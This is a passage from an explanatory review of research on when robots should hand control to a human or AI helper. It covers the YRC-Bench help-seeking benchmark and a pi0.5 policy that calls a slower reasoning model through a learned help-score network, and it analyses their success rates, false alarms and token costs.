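*Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024), an editorial that discusses this work, identifies two limits of using a language model as the only controller of autonomy switching. The model may respond differently to the same situation, and the connection to a cloud server adds a delay. Both problems are worse in a handoff than in a conversation. An operator can't learn to anticipate switches that happen inconsistently, and a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second, the top speed in Chiou and colleagues' experiments,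 travels 0.8 metres while waiting two seconds for a reply.

Newer models are faster and more capable than GPT-4, but prompting one to decide when to switch control still leaves the objective vague. Designers don't have to specify a penalty for unnecessary handoffs, and they can't easily check what penalty the model's choices imply.

### Learning to ask before meeting the helper

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies a stricter version of the problem, in which the robot has to learn when to ask for help without an expert present. The expert is absent during training because the robot has already mastered its training tasks and an expert's time is expensive. The robot first meets the expert when it moves to harder tasks. At every step, the switching policy decides whether the robot's own policy (the "novice") or the expert acts, so it also has to decide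 when to take control back.

Whenever the expert acts, the reward for that step is:

r = R − α × R̄

R is the reward from the task itself, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the penalty for asking for help. Suppose R̄ is 1 and, in some situation, the expert would earn 1 per step and the novice 0.4. Asking for help then yields 1 − α per step, so the robot should ask if α is below 0.6. Danesh and colleagues test each policy at six values of α and combine the results into one score, so their benchmark, YRC-Bench, doesn't depend on a single value. Anyone who uses such a policy on a real robot still has to choose one.

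To compare candidate policies without the expert, the novice stands in for the expert, since it is already good at the training tasks, and a weakened version of the novice takes its place. In the robot-arm tasks, for example, the novice had learned from 100 demonstrations and the weakened version from 10. The candidate that does best with this pair is then used in the real test.

The method works only if the weakened version does about as badly on the training tasks as the novice will on the new ones. The designer therefore needs a small amount of data about the new tasks, namely roughly how badly the novice will do on them. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not match the two performances closely enough.

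### The gap to the best possible policy

The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments (3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks). Some methods hand control to the expert when the novice's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold. Others do so when the scene looks unlike the training data, and the simplest does so at random, with a probability chosen using the stand-ins. For comparison, they also trained reinforcement learning policies on the new tasks with the expert present. The problem doesn't allow such training, but the results show roughly what performance is possible.

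No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random did surprisingly well, partly because the reward has no penalty for changing who is in control. A robot that asks on a random half of its steps changes control about every second step, which no human operator could follow. A penalty for switching, like the one in Balazadeh and colleagues' model, would make random asking much less attractive.

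The ordinary methods came close to the best possible policy in three environments, including a maze with lava where the novice was confident on safe ground and uncertain near the edge. They fell well short in the robot-arm tasks. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest reinforcement learning policy scored 0.83. In the other four arm tasks, the reinforcement learning policies scored at least 21% to 40% higher.

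To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing between the candidate policies by their true test results instead of the stand-ins made little difference in most environments, so the stand-ins were good enough. Replacing the candidates with reinforcement learning policies gave large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers conclude that a threshold on one number is too simple a policy.

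The reinforcement learning policies also had the advantage of practising on the new tasks with the real expert, so it is unclear how much of the gap a more complex policy could close without that practice. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when they could observe the scene directly than when they could observe only the novice's internal signals. This suggests that a network trained only to do a task contains little usable information about when it will fail.

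### A robot policy that calls a stronger model

The expert can be an AI model instead of a person. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, October 2026) connects π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm quickly, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that reasons better about unusual situations but is much slower. An earlier system had Astra review π0.5's proposals continually, which took time even when the proposals were fine.

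Sun and colleagues left π0.5 unchanged and added CALL, a small network with about 480,000 parameters. It reads π0.5's internal features, the arm's state and the planned movements, and produces a help score from 0 to 1. π0.5 plans ten movements at a time and carries out five before planning again, and CALL gives a new score with each plan. Control passes to Astra in either of two cases:

- At least four of the last five scores are above an ordinary threshold.
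- The latest score is above a second, "hard" threshold.

A cooldown of six plans separates calls, as in TEAR's gate, but a score above the hard threshold overrides it. Once Astra has control, it receives two camera images, the instruction, the recent history and π0.5's latest proposal. It can return control immediately or send 30 to 50 small corrections, then check the scene again and decide whether to continue.

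To make the training labels, the researchers restored a saved moment in a simulator and ran π0.5 on the task several times from there. If K of M runs succeeded, the label is 1 − K/M, so one success in five gives a help label of 0.8. No person has to mark the right moment for a handoff or write a reward for asking for help. But the method needs a simulator that can restart from any moment and detect success.

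CALL also needs a lot of task data. It was trained on 5,055 saved states, and 37 of the 40 test tasks had their own version of the network. The paper calls these versions task-specific but also describes the tasks as held out, so it is unclear whether each version was trained on its own task.

### Four more successes in 200 attempts

On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 191 of 200 attempts (95.5%). With Astra available, it succeeded in 195 (97.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of the improvement came in the hardest group of ten tasks, where successes rose from 43 to 47 out of 50.

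CALL brought in Astra during 61 attempts. In 48 of them, Astra returned control without moving the arm. Every attempt in which Astra didn't move the arm succeeded. It did move the arm in the other 13, of which eight succeeded (62%) and five failed. When Sun and colleagues restarted π0.5 alone from the moments just before those 13 takeovers, it succeeded 51% of the time, so Astra's gain was one or two successes over 13 attempts. In one task, π0.5 alone succeeded in all five restarts, but the attempt in which Astra took over had failed.

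The restarts may not reliably show what would have happened without help. In another task, π0.5 succeeded in only 3 of 25 restarts from the moments when CALL first asked for help. In the five original attempts, Astra had returned control without acting, and π0.5 had succeeded every time. A call also deletes π0.5's remaining planned movements and makes it plan again, which might help by itself. A version that planned again without calling Astra would have tested this.

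CALL also raised many false alarms. In one group of easy tasks, it called Astra in 38% of attempts, although π0.5 succeeded in 96% of restarts from the moments of those calls. Sun and colleagues think the training data for these tasks contained too many failures.

### The price of a helper that is not a person

If Astra had been a human operator, those 48 calls would have interrupted the operator without any benefit. A model doesn't get tired or lose its place in other work, and separate copies can help several robots at once. Asking a model mostly uses computing and adds delay, which are easier to measure than a person's workload.

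Calling Astra used many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) and slowed the robot considerably. Astra used about 3.2 million tokens over the 200 attempts, or roughly 800,000 for each additional success. Attempts without a call ran at nearly full speed, but the average over all attempts fell from 8.3 movements per second to 2.6. Astra's share of the movements was 12.4% across all tasks. The paper's abstract gives 5.5%, which leaves out the hardest group of tasks, the only one where the success rate rose.

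The simulated scene also stays still while Astra decides what to do. A real cup would keep tipping over during this delay, so the delay may do the most harm when the robot needs help most urgently.

A robot should ask for help more readily when the penalty for asking is smaller. In the doorway example, where the penalty was 3, asking was worthwhile if the operator raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty for asking a model is 0.3, an improvement of more than 1 point is enough. The robot can then tolerate many more false alarms, but it still shouldn't ask where the helper does worse than the robot. CALL's labels can't identify those situations because they measure only how often π0.5 fails alone. Labels that also recorded how often Astra succeeds from the same moments would show where its help is worthwhile, but collecting them would use many more tokens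 during training.
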